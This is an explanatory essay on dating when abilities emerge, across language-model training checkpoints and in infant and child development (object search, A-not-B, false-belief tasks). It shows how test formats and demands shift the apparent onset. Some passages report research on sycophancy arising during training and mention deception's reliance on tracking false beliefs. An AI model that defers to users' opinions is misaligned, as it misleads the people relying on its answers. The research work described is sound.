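# Dating when AI capabilities emerge during training, and how task demands distort the date

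## What it means to date a capability

Researchers date a language model's capability by finding when in training the model first passes a test of it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, in many thousands of small steps. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, and anyone with access to them can give each one the same test. Researchers do this to learn which part of training produces an ability, and sometimes how early a worrying one arrives. Developmental psychologists date children's abilities in much the same way, and they have disagreed about the results for decades because a child may pass one test of an ability years before another.

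Suppose a researcher gives a checkpoint from early in training two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asks it to reply with 1 or 2 to show which is better English. It replies 2. The researcher then drops the question and measures how probable the model makes each sentence as text. The correct sentence is more probable. The two sentences come from *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024). Whether this checkpoint grasps subject–verb agreement depends on how the model works and on what one means by a capability.

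### Tokens, probabilities and checkpoints

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. It can also compute the probability of a sentence that somebody else wrote by multiplying together the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, each given the tokens before it.

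A written answer and a comparison of probabilities therefore use the same distribution in different ways. In a made-up example, a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 2% and the wrong answer 1%, and spreads the other 97% over continuations that don't answer it, such as a second question. The model passes the comparison because the right answer is more probable than the wrong one, but a sampled written answer would be right only about one time in fifty.

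Training starts from random weights. At each step the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. Researchers measure a checkpoint's age in steps or in tokens processed. The long first phase, pretraining, uses a large general corpus and produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, reason at length or behave as they want. Some add a shorter phase between the two, called mid-training, that uses selected data. For example, in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion weights: 100 from pretraining, two from mid-training and a stage for handling long texts, and three from post-training.

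The split between the two readings also appears in everyday benchmarking. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, distinguishes two ways to pose a multiple-choice question. A tester can show labeled options and score the model's prediction of the label, or insert the text of each option as the answer and score it by its token probabilities. The label format is unnatural for a model that has only learned to continue text. *OLMoE* (2024), which describes the training of another open model, reports that scores by answer letter on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, start to rise only later in training, at around one trillion tokens for that model, because the multiple-choice skill itself comes late. A reader who used this rise to date the model's exam knowledge would actually be dating its ability to answer with a letter.

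*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) tests each base model in both formats and keeps the better score. This is sensible for comparing finished models. But if the same rule were applied to each checkpoint, the better-scoring format could change partway through training, and the resulting curve would combine scores from two different tests.

### Capability and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that people who compare machines with humans had neglected this distinction. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. A listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses has run out of working memory but still knows the grammar.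 But an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

Failure alone cannot show whether an ability is missing or something else prevented its use. Removing the suspected obstacle and testing again can help. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that poor motor control had hidden what they knew. In Firestone's other example, removing the obstacle did not reveal the missing ability. Chimpanzees do not speak, and perhaps only their vocal tract prevents it, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Unless results like this can count as evidence that an ability is missing, anyone can blame the test for any failure.

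Researchers who work on language models mostly say "capability" where Chomsky said "competence". Millière and Rathkopf define competence without reference to knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. This leaves open much of what counts as "ideal". The philosophers Harding and Sharadin offered a tighter definition in 2024: a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) build on this definition in *Just aware enough*.

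"Reliably" excludes lucky successes. "Suitable conditions" allows for a prompt or answer format that fits the model, so a model's failure under one prompt is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Harding and Sharadin apply "tries" to a program without implying any mental state. An output counts as a try at a task when the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task, which can be checked by altering the question. If a model answers "Paris" because it is answering a question about the capital of France, the answer should change when Spain replaces France and stay the same when only the wording changes. A model that has memorised an answer key will do well on the original items and badly on new ones.

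In the grammar case, one pair of sentences proves nothing, since a model with no grammar at all would prefer the right sentence half the time. If the checkpoint's preference holds over hundreds of pairs of different kinds, and does not rest on something irrelevant like "has" being the more common word, then the checkpoint can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, regardless of what it writes when asked to answer 1 or 2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view of base models that cannot reply in the format a test requires. Telling the sentences apart is a narrower capability than the name "grammar" suggests. Somebody who wants a proofreader needs a model that can judge sentences on request, and for that purpose the 1-or-2 question is the right test.

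### Task demands

Whether a test is fair depends on what it is for. A task demand is a feature of a test that makes it harder in a way unrelated to the ability the test should measure. Hu and Frank (2024) borrow this idea from developmental psychology in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. In their experiments, they found that less demanding tests detect abilities earlier in training.

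A task demand differs from the difficulty of the skill being tested. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. Turning the sum into a story about apples leaves the arithmetic unchanged but adds a demand, because the model must also extract the sum from the story. An apple story that adds two and three is therefore an easier test than adding two twelve-digit numbers in bare symbols, even though it has more demands.

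Hu and Frank concede that their notion of task demands is informal. Millière and Rathkopf add that the feature must actually lower performance and must be conceptually independent of the ability in question. An experiment can settle the first condition, but the second depends on how the ability is defined, and people disagree about that. Webb and colleagues found that language models match or beat the average person on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. Whether the low score shows a weakness in analogy or only in counting depends on whether counting is part of analogy. Anyone dating "analogical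 reasoning" across checkpoints would get a different date under each definition, and more data would not settle which definition is right.

### A worked example

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how far a demand can move a date. Let c(t) be the chance that the model has what a question requires at training step t, and d(t) the chance that it can handle the format. If success takes both, performance is roughly c(t) × d(t). Let both follow the usual S-shaped curve with a scale of 5,000 steps, the ability centred on step 20,000 and the format on step 60,000:

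c(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 20,000)/5,000))

d(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 60,000)/5,000))

| Training step | Ability, c | Format, d | Score on the demanding test, c × d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 40,000 | 98% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 60,000 | 99.97% | 50% | 50% |
| 80,000 | over 99.9% | 98% | 98% |

A pure test, which measures only c, crosses 50% at step 20,000. The demanding test crosses 50% at about step 60,003. Its curve near that point is nearly identical to the curve for d, so the crossing shows when the model learned the format. From about step 31,000 to step 49,000, the ability is above 90% while the score on the demanding test is below 10%.

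How accurately the test dates the ability depends on when the model learns the format. If the model had mastered the format by step 5,000, the same demanding test would have dated the ability almost perfectly. If both curves were centred on step 20,000, their product would cross 50% near step 24,400, about 4,400 steps after the midpoint of each curve.

The formula is too simple in at least one respect, because it assumes that a format has the same effect whatever the question is about. Taking logarithms turns c × d into a sum, with one term for the fact and one for the task. Elhelo and colleagues tested a sum of that kind on 230 facts, such as (France, capital, Paris), in six formats, from completing a sentence to judging a statement true or false. That sum did not fit the data at any checkpoint. In the final model, the interaction between particular facts and particular formats explained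 23% of the variance.

Once a model retrieves a fact in one format and can handle a second format for at least a quarter of the facts, it should retrieve that fact in the second format too. In 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, it did not. A quarter is a low threshold, so some of these failures may still come from trouble with the format. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether "knows the capital of France" always has a single date, even when the model can handle the format.

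### Two ways to get the date wrong

A date can be too late because task demands mask the ability, or too early because the model passes the test by a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate these errors with a student who knows the material but fails from nerves and another who passes by cheating.

For a dangerous ability, such as helping with an attack on a computer network, dating it too late is a more serious mistake than dating it too early. In the worked example, the checkpoint at step 45,000 scores under 5% on the demanding test and 99% on the pure one. A developer who relied on the demanding test would treat the model as harmless, but a user who found a better prompt might discover the ability. Dating the ability too early leads to unnecessary restrictions on the model, and people look for the cause in the wrong stretch of training data.

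Dating an ability too early or too late can do harm when the ability bears on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. To deceive someone, for example, a model needs some way to track what that person wrongly believes. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 models short stories in which a character either sees an object being moved or misses it. Ending the story with "thinks the book is in the" instead of "goes to get the book from the" raised scores when the character's belief was false and lowered them when it was true. One explanation they offer is that people tend to write "thinks" where belief and fact differ, so the word alone pushes a model towards the place where the object is not. They do not conclude that the models lack the real ability. But a date based only on false-belief stories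 containing "thinks" could mark when a model learned this association, and researchers might then study that checkpoint for an ability it does not have. If developers want the ability, as with recognising a harmful request, a date that is too early gives them false reassurance. A date that is too late can lead them to blame post-training for what pretraining had already produced, and to try to fix it in post-training.

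The remedies partly conflict. Reducing a test to a choice between two strings removes demands, but it also makes it easier for a crude cue to determine the choice. This is a good reason to use a battery of tasks rather than a single one, as Meertens and colleagues advise.

### What a date has to specify

A reported date means little unless its author specifies the ability, the test, the pass rule, the checkpoints and the training run. Elhelo and colleagues specify all five. The ability is retrieving a given fact, and the test is one of six formats. A checkpoint passes if its mean probability for the correct answer, corrected for chance, is above 0.6. The checkpoints are the 105 listed earlier, from the published run of OLMo-3-7B. A different pass rule may give a different date for the same training run.

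A capability emerges somewhere between the last checkpoint that fails and the first that passes, so the choice of checkpoints limits how precisely it can be dated. If the first available checkpoint already passes, the evidence gives only a latest possible date. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces the tendency to give way to a user's opinion through three families of models. In K2-Horizon 3.7B, the tendency was already present at the first available checkpoint and showed no trend over 53 checkpoints.

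The other two families had different onsets. In OLMo-3 7B, one measure of sycophancy jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when data containing instructions was added during mid-training. In Apertus v1 8B, the same measure stayed low through 15 trillion tokens of pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 only when post-training began. These models differ in size, data and recipe, so comparing them does not show how much two runs of one recipe would differ. It does show that none of the three dates can be used as the point at which language models in general become sycophantic.

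## Object search in infancy: how the required response changes the age of success

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget dated its beginnings to about nine months, when infants start to search for hidden things. Researchers later measured how long infants looked at an event, without requiring them to search, and found signs of object permanence before four months. Psychologists still dispute what causes this gap of about five months.

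### Piaget's search tasks

When Piaget covered an attractive toy with a cloth, infants younger than about nine months did nothing to get it back, although they could lift a cloth and grasp a toy. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) recount in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* that he had seen apparent signs of object permanence earlier. Infants of four to nine months looked further along the path of a moving object after losing sight of it, and reached for something they had dropped. Piaget thought they were only continuing an action they had already begun. An infant who believes that a ball is behind a cushion should try something else if the first reach fails, such as lifting the cushion, and infants did not do this until the fourth of his six stages. He wrote that before then the object is "a mere image which reenters the void as soon as it vanishes", meaning that the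 infant does not believe it still exists.

Infants who have begun to search for hidden objects make a mistake called the A-not-B error. Diamond and Goldman-Rakic (1989) describe a version of the test in *Comparison of human infants and rhesus monkeys on Piaget's AB task*. The infant sits on a parent's lap at a table with two wells. While the infant watches, the experimenter puts a toy in one well, A, and covers both wells at the same time. For a few seconds, the parent holds the infant's arms while the experimenter calls and counts aloud to make the infant look up. Then the parent lets go. After the infant has found the toy at A one to three times, the experimenter hides it in full view at B, and the infant reaches for A. Piaget took this to mean that the infant still thinks of the toy as something one gets by reaching to A.

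Diamond tested 25 infants in this way every two weeks until they were a year old. In sessions where they made the error, infants who had just found the toy were right 79% of the time when it was hidden in the same place again and 34% of the time when it was hidden in the other place. Guessing would have given 50%, so their errors were not random.

The age at which infants stop making the error depends on how long they have to wait. At 8 months about half the infants still made the error at delays of two seconds or less, and at 9 months only 3 of the 25 did. By 9.5 months more than half could wait five seconds without making it. At 12 months the delay needed to produce the error averaged just over ten seconds. Depending on the delay chosen, a researcher could have reported an onset of 8, 9.5 or 12 months for the same infants on the same task. Figures also vary between laboratories. Sanders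 and Johnson (2021) cite one study in which the delay infants could bridge grew from 2 seconds at 7.5 months to 12 seconds at 12 months, and another in which infants could bridge 10 to 20 seconds by 9 months.

Six infants older than 11 months did the task at two delays within one session. All six made the error at the longer delay, and none made it when the delay was two or three seconds shorter. Infants don't gain and lose object permanence within a session, so the delay looks like a task demand, unless one counts remembering where the toy went as part of the ability.

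### Measuring looks instead of reaches

Baillargeon and her co-authors suspected that Piaget's date reflected a different skill from the one he meant to measure. To get a toy from under a cloth, an infant must move the cloth in order to grasp the toy, and infants begin to combine actions like this at about nine months. If so, this later skill determined the age of success, as the answer format determined the date in the worked example.

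Their own test required only looking. They showed 21 infants, on average 5 months and 12 days old, a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. They repeated this until most infants looked for no more than half as long as they had at first, a decline called habituation. The experimenters then stood a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box had gone, an illusion created with a one-way mirror and a second, empty stage. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, and a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in ten thousand. If they had forgotten the box, they should have looked longer at the shorter movement, which was new to them.

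The researchers tested another 22 infants to check whether infants simply like to watch a screen swing all the way over. They put the box to one side of the screen, so both movements were possible. This group had no overall preference, though infants who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials.

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the test with younger infants. Their average looking times, in seconds, were:

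| Infants | Full swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months, box behind screen (12) | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4.5 months, no box (12) | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| Almost 4 months, box, fast habituators (9) | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Almost 4 months, box, slow habituators (11) | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3.5 months, toy behind screen, fast habituators (12) | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3.5 months, toy behind screen, slow habituators (12) | 23.2 | 26.4 |

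Neither of the younger groups showed an effect as a whole; it appeared only in infants who had quickly lost interest in the empty screen. Baillargeon first divided the infants this way after noticing the pattern in her data, which is weak evidence, but she found the same pattern when she applied the same dividing line to 24 new infants. So the often-quoted age of three and a half months describes about half of the infants she tested. She could not tell whether the slower infants were bored and fussy or really behind the others. If they were bored, the looking test demands sustained attention, and even this test gives a date that is too late.

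### Haith's objection

The psychologist Marshall Haith objected in 1998 to inferring so much knowledge from looking times. *Object and event representation in toddlers* (Keen and Shutts, 2007) attributes to him and several others the point that an infant can recognise that something is odd without having predicted where the object would be. To search for the object, the infant has to make that prediction.

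Diamond (1998), in *Understanding the A-not-B Error*, illustrates the difference with an experiment on newborns by Rachel Clifton. A tone came before each taste of glucose. Their heart rates did not change in anticipation when they heard the tone, but slowed on the rare occasions when no glucose followed. Diamond also points out that researchers judge reaches to A against a perfect score, but looking against chance. A group that does somewhat better than chance can therefore pass by looking and fail by reaching, even if the infants know the same amount in both cases.

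Spelke (1998) replied that Haith and other critics had their own preference for theories in which infants learn everything about objects from experience, and that the evidence did not support it. She argued that studies of infants had not yet ruled out any position between that one and fully innate knowledge. But a theory of where infants' knowledge comes from does not establish how much of it they need in order to look at an event for a long time.

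### Toddlers who look but cannot find

Keen (2003), in *Representation of Objects and Events*, drew attention to evidence that older children often search poorly too, which would be unexpected if infants failed only because they cannot combine actions. Two-year-olds fail some search problems that seem to need the same knowledge of solid objects as the drawbridge test. A general inability to follow hidden objects probably does not explain these failures. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, began with children aged two and two and a half because children of that age can solve tasks in which an object moves out of sight.

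In the version from Keen's laboratory, a ball rolls down a ramp and behind a screen with four doors, where a barrier stops it. The top of the barrier sticks out above the screen, so a child who understands the set-up only has to open the door beside it. No two-year-old in the original experiment did better than chance, and only 3 of 16 children aged two and a half did. Three-year-olds solve the task readily. The younger children searched eagerly, could open the doors and stopped when they found the ball.

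Keen and Shutts review a series of attempts to find out what makes the search task hard for two-year-olds. In one, experimenters lowered the screen only after the children had seen the ball stop, so the children didn't have to work out what the barrier would do, yet only 2 of 18 beat chance. Flashing red lights on the barrier raised scores by a few percentage points at most. Showing part of the hidden object helped far more. When a pompom attached to a toy car was visible through a window in the door, two-year-olds were nearly perfect, but when the barrier was visible through the window instead, they performed at chance.

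Hood and colleagues gave the same children both kinds of test. Two-and-a-half-year-olds looked longer when opened doors revealed the ball on the wrong side of the barrier, but then failed to search correctly. The looking test was flawed because the ball always rolled from the same direction, so the wrong side was also the unfamiliar side. Mash and colleagues rolled the ball from both directions and had a puppet open a door and find nothing. Two-year-olds looked longer when the puppet had chosen the right door. They seem to have expected the ball in that exact spot, which weakens Haith's objection for toddlers. However, the open door let them see the empty spot beside the barrier, which a child who has to search must imagine.

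Another experiment suggests that this matters. Seventeen two-year-olds had to place a doll on the ramp where she would catch the ball. They were right 49% of the time when they could see the whole ramp, but only 32% of the time with the screen in place, no better than choosing among four doors at random. The 49% is more impressive than it seems because an open ramp offers many more wrong places to put the doll than four doors do.

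These results are hard to reconcile with the simple account that looking reveals infants' full ability and clumsy hands hide it for a few months, because two-year-olds can use their hands well enough for the ramp task. Either the ramp task adds demands that the drawbridge test lacks, such as imagining a hidden layout, or infants' long looks come from something less than the knowledge that guides a search.

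### Masked knowledge

Diamond is among those who think that infants have the knowledge but something else keeps them from using it. In her account, success on A-not-B requires memory for where the toy went and inhibition, the ability to hold back a response that has just been rewarded. She still defends this view in *Insights from a Career at the Border of Developmental Psychology* (Diamond, 2025). If she is right, either demand alone should cause some errors and both together should cause the most, which is roughly what happens. Infants sometimes reach to A even when the covers are transparent and there is nothing to remember. With a long enough delay, they sometimes fail at A, where there is no old habit to resist. They fail most when the toy has moved, the covers are opaque and they have to wait.

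Diamond and Goldman-Rakic also removed part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, from four adult monkeys. These monkeys then made the A-not-B error at delays of two to five seconds, while monkeys with damage further back did not. Before the operation, one of the four had passed a nearly identical test at delays of up to two minutes. The surgery probably did not remove its belief that hidden objects still exist, especially since these monkeys, like most infants past eight months, tried the other well when the first was empty. Forgetting alone does not explain the pattern, because monkeys with damage to the hippocampus, a structure needed for longer-lasting memory, fail at delays of 30 seconds but do so as often at A as at B.

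If the knowledge is merely masked, infants should pass a version of A-not-B that requires no reach. Ahmed and Ruffman (1998), in *Why do infants make A not B errors in a search task*, hid a toy at A, moved it to B, and after a delay took it out of one place or the other. Infants of 8 to 12 months looked longer when the toy came out of A, even after delays at which they would have searched in the wrong place. People often cite Baillargeon and Graber's *Evidence of Location Memory in 8-Month-Old Infants in a Nonsearch AB Task* (1988) for the same result. Diamond objected in 1998 that this study included no trials at B, where the error occurs, though her 2025 review describes it as if it had included them.

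Other findings are hard to explain as a failure of inhibition. Infants make the error even after only watching someone hide and reveal the toy at A, when they have no rewarded reach to repeat. More trials at A should strengthen the habit, but infants are about as likely to err after one as after three, and Diamond admits that this is a problem for her account. Bjork and Cummings (1984) argued that the error results largely from using only two wells, since any wrong reach on a B trial then has to go to A. When they used more hiding places, they found no tendency to choose A. Diamond's group did find one when they covered all the wells at once, so the disagreement depends partly on how the experimenter covers the wells.

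### Graded knowledge

In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (1997), Munakata, McClelland and colleagues reject the assumption that an infant either has object permanence or lacks it. They suggest that the brain represents a hidden object by keeping some neurons active after it disappears, and that this activity grows stronger with experience. A weak representation may be enough to make an infant look longer when something unexpected happens but too weak to make the infant reach for the hidden object. The researchers built small neural networks that learned in this gradual way and showed similar differences between tasks.

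Both this account and the masking account can explain why infants of about six months reach for objects in the dark but not for objects under a cover. Spelke (2001) observes that the contrast suggests a limit on action, because in the dark an infant can reach straight for the object. But darkness also keeps the infant from seeing a cover where the toy used to be, and that sight might overwhelm a weak representation of the toy.

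Munakata's group therefore kept the action the same whether the toy was visible or hidden. They taught 7-month-olds to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach, then put a transparent or an opaque screen in front of the toy. Some trials had no toy, to measure how often infants pulled the towel anyway. The 12 infants who learned the skill and finished the test had seven trials of each kind. With the transparent screen, they pulled the towel in on an average of 5.1 trials with a toy and 2.3 without one. With the opaque screen, they did so on 3.2 and 2.5. The infants could perform the action, but the toy influenced it much less when they could not see it.

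This counts against the idea that infants fail only because they cannot combine actions. The evidence is thin, though, because the study had 12 infants and the difference passes the usual statistical threshold only because the researchers had predicted its direction. The result is also weaker evidence against Diamond's version of masking than against the simplest version, because an opaque screen adds a demand on memory. A successful retrieval took about eleven seconds, and infants of this age struggle with delays of two seconds.

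In the masking account, the ability emerges at a particular age, which a test without added demands would reveal. In the graded account, the representation strengthens with age, and an infant passes a task once the representation is strong enough for it. Looking requires the weakest representation, reaching in the dark a stronger one, and reaching under a cloth the strongest, so infants succeed at the three tasks at different ages. But unless researchers can say in advance how strong a representation each task needs, they can fit the graded account to almost any order of successes after the fact, including the toddlers' failure at the ramp.

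### Reaching without hidden knowledge

In 1999, Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues went further. They argued that the A-not-B error arises from looking, reaching and the memory of recent reaches, and that infants have no separate belief about the toy that the error could be hiding. On their account, each reach to A leaves a memory that makes the next reach more likely to go there, while the influence of the new cue at B fades during the delay. If so, infants should make the error even without a toy, and a change in the body should disrupt it. They reported that infants kept reaching to A when the experimenter only drew attention to one of two lids, and that standing infants up between the A and B trials reduced the error.

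Ruffman (2001), in *Understanding A-not-B errors as a function of object representation*, accepted that infants can repeat an earlier response when no object is involved. He argued that the task still involves representing the object, because infants do well in versions where they do not search, and he attributed the errors to lapses of attention. The results with lids show that the error alone cannot be evidence of what an infant believes about hidden objects, but they do not explain why infants look longer at a screen that seems to pass through a box.

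### Changing one demand at a time

The towel experiment is a good model for finding out why a test is hard. Earlier researchers had found that five-month-olds retrieve toys from under transparent covers but not opaque ones. That comparison may not isolate the effect of hiding, because an infant who can see the toy may grab straight at it and knock the cover away by accident, so the transparent cover may also require less skill. Munakata's group put the toy out of reach, where grabbing at it didn't help. They also ran trials without a toy, as Baillargeon ran trials without a box, to check that the infants were responding to the object itself.

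Even a well-controlled series of tests may not give one true date. In his lecture notes *Origins of Mind*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill reports that infants' looking suggests they know where an unseen object is at about 2.5 months, but their searching doesn't suggest this until after 7 months. He argues that the problem is how to describe the infant's state of mind, not just how to measure an age. If Munakata and her colleagues are right, a five-month-old has a representation of the object that can make the infant look longer but can't yet guide reaching. The date when object permanence appeared then depends on which of these abilities the term requires.

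## False-belief tests in children and the gap between looking and answering

Children usually begin to correctly answer questions about other people's mistaken beliefs at about age four. Some researchers who recorded only where children look have found signs of the same understanding at 15 months. This gap is much wider than the one in object search, and several of the results supporting the earlier age have failed to replicate.

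Psychologists call the ability to reason about what people believe, want and intend "theory of mind". A false-belief task tests part of this ability by checking whether a child expects someone to act on a belief that is no longer true.

### The standard task

Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, devised the task and gave it to children aged three to nine. In the best-known version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard. While he is out playing, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child being tested has to show where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Each child heard two stories of this kind. No child aged three to four pointed to the right place both times, but 57% of those aged four to six did, as did 86% of those aged six to nine.

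Most three-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the drawer, where the chocolate really is, so they score well below the 50% that guessing would give. They do about as badly when asked about their own earlier beliefs. For example, a child opens a crayon box, finds candy, and has to say what he or she had expected to find. Sobel notes in *Growing out of your own mind* that an early meta-analysis found little difference between this question and one about somebody else.

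Bloom and German (2000) listed what the false-belief task requires besides understanding that beliefs can be false. The child has to follow two characters, work out that one of them could not see the object being moved, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is about where that character will look, not where she should. But three-year-olds typically pass a version in which the character watches the move and so has a true belief, according to Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020). The story and question are nearly the same in both versions, so trouble following them cannot fully explain why three-year-olds fail the false-belief version. That version does add one demand, because the child has to hold back the object's real location, which is the correct answer in the true-belief version.

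More recently, researchers have found that many four- and five-year-olds get the true-belief version wrong. These children may be assuming that someone who has been away doesn't know where the object is and will pick the wrong place. When there are only two places, this cruder rule gives the right answer in the false-belief version. If that is how four-year-olds pass, even the usual date is too early.

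### Easier versions and the age trend

By the late 1990s, researchers had made the task easier in many ways, and some reported that three-year-olds could pass it. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 591 test conditions from 178 studies. It left out conditions in which fewer than 60% of the children could answer control questions such as where the chocolate really was, so most of the children in the data had followed the story.

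Four changes to the task raised scores: presenting the move as a trick on the character, letting the child help carry it out, drawing attention to what the character thinks, and removing the object so that it is in neither place. Age, country and these four changes together accounted for 55% of the variation in scores. None of the changes removed the effect of age. On average, children got half the questions right at about three years and eight months, and the odds of a correct answer nearly tripled with each further year.

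The helpful changes to the task raised scores by similar amounts at every age. If three-year-olds understood belief as well as five-year-olds do, and failed only because one demand masked what they knew, removing that demand should have brought the two ages close together. If the odds of success triple each year, a change that doubles them moves the age of 50% success about eight months earlier, but scores still climb just as steeply with age. Wellman and his co-authors concluded that children's concept of belief itself changes in the preschool years.

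The data don't fully support that conclusion. An easier task may still contain other demands, and children get better at coping with those as they grow. The meta-analysis, whose search for studies ended in January 1998, is good evidence against masking by any single demand that researchers had removed by then, but weaker evidence against masking by several demands at once.

### Looking to the right place and giving the wrong answer

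In 1994, Wendy Clements and Josef Perner acted out a false-belief story for children. Before asking the usual question, they prompted the children to think about where the character would go and recorded where they looked. About 90% of those between two years eleven months and four and a half looked at the place where the character had left the object, but only about 45% gave that place as their answer. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, point out that when the character had seen the object being moved, the children looked at the new place. They were therefore not just looking at the object's first location.

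Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, removed language from the test. They showed 56 infants, with an average age of 15 months and 7 days, an actor who hid a toy slice of watermelon in a green box opposite a yellow one. In two more trials, she reached into the green box again. Then the toy or one of the boxes moved by itself, and the actor either watched through an opening in the back wall or could not see because the opening was shut. Finally, she reached into one of the boxes. As in the drawbridge experiment, the researchers assumed that infants look longer at something they did not expect.

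| Before the final reach | Toy is in | Actor thinks it is in | Infants looked longer at a reach into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor saw the yellow box move and return | Green | Green | Yellow |
| Actor saw the toy move to yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| Toy moved to yellow unseen by the actor | Yellow | Green | Yellow |
| Actor saw the toy move to yellow, but not its return to green | Green | Yellow | Green |

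The difference was statistically significant in every row, although each row compares two groups of only seven infants. It would have been reversed in the last two rows if infants had expected the actor to reach for the toy's real location, and in the second and fourth rows if they had expected her to repeat her earlier reaches into the green box.

Infants could still produce all the results in the table by using a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Onishi and Baillargeon acknowledged this but gave two reasons for preferring an explanation in terms of belief. The first was their assumption that children are born with a system that interprets behaviour in terms of mental states, which is much of what their critics dispute. The second was a set of experiments in which infants predicted where an actor would search even though she had to infer the toy's location from clues.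 This is the right kind of evidence, but at the time they had presented it only at conferences.

### Two-year-olds who answer the question

If the standard question masks an ability that infants already have, two-year-olds should be able to answer a sufficiently easy version. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016), in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*, made two changes to the standard task. The first was to keep the child from knowing where the object ends up. In their picture-book story, Emma finds an apple in one of two containers, moves it to the other and goes out to play. Her brother then finds the apple and takes it away. When Emma returns, the child sees pictures of the two containers and has to point to the one where she will look. Not knowing where the apple is should weaken the child's temptation to point to it. Earlier researchers had already tried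 this change, but it had usually raised the scores of children aged three and under only to chance.

The second change was practice in answering. Twice during the story, the experimenter showed the child a pair of pictures, first asking where Emma's apple was (with an apple and a banana) and later where her ball was (with a frisbee and a ball). This gave the child practice with "where" questions and with choosing between two pictures, and taught the child that a page with two pictures meant a question was coming. It gave no information about Emma's beliefs. The other versions removed parts of the practice or put back the temptation.

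| Version of the task | Pointed to the container where Emma had left the apple |
|---|---|
| Apple taken away; two practice questions, two pictures each | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Apple taken away; two practice questions, one picture each | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Apple taken away; one practice question | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Apple taken away; no practice questions | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Apple moved to the other container; two practice questions, two pictures each | 7 of 32 (22%) |

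Only the first result is reliably above chance, and the last is reliably below it. In the second version, 13 of 16 children aged about 33 months answered correctly, but only 6 of 16 aged about 30 months did. Setoh and colleagues conclude that toddlers understand false beliefs and fail when a task's combined demands are too much for them. As a precedent, they cite the debate over infants' search for hidden objects, but they overstate the agreement when they describe it as settled in favour of processing demands.

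The large drop in the last row shows that it matters whether the child knows where the apple is. The evidence for the effect of practice is weaker, because chance could easily produce a difference of 25 against 19 between two groups of 32. The researchers also excluded 24 toddlers for not pointing in the practice or test trials, so the 78% applies only to children who were willing to answer.

The first and last rows also fit a simpler explanation, that toddlers who hear "apple" point to the last place it was. This habit gives the right answer when the brother takes the apple away, because the apple was last in the container where Emma thinks it is. It gives the wrong answer when he moves the apple to the other container. In both versions, 25 of the 32 children pointed to the apple's last known place. To distinguish this habit from an understanding of belief, a test would have to show the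 brother moving the apple to the other container and then taking it away, so that the last place it was is no longer where Emma thinks it is.

### Rival explanations

Renée Baillargeon, Rose Scott and Alan Leslie think that children understand false beliefs from infancy but that the standard task overloads them. In Leslie's account, people first assume that others share their beliefs, which is usually a sensible guess, and must suppress this assumption when it is wrong. Wang and Leslie (2016), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, found the same bias in the eye movements of preschoolers and adults in tasks without speech. If they are right, looking tests also require children to suppress this assumption.

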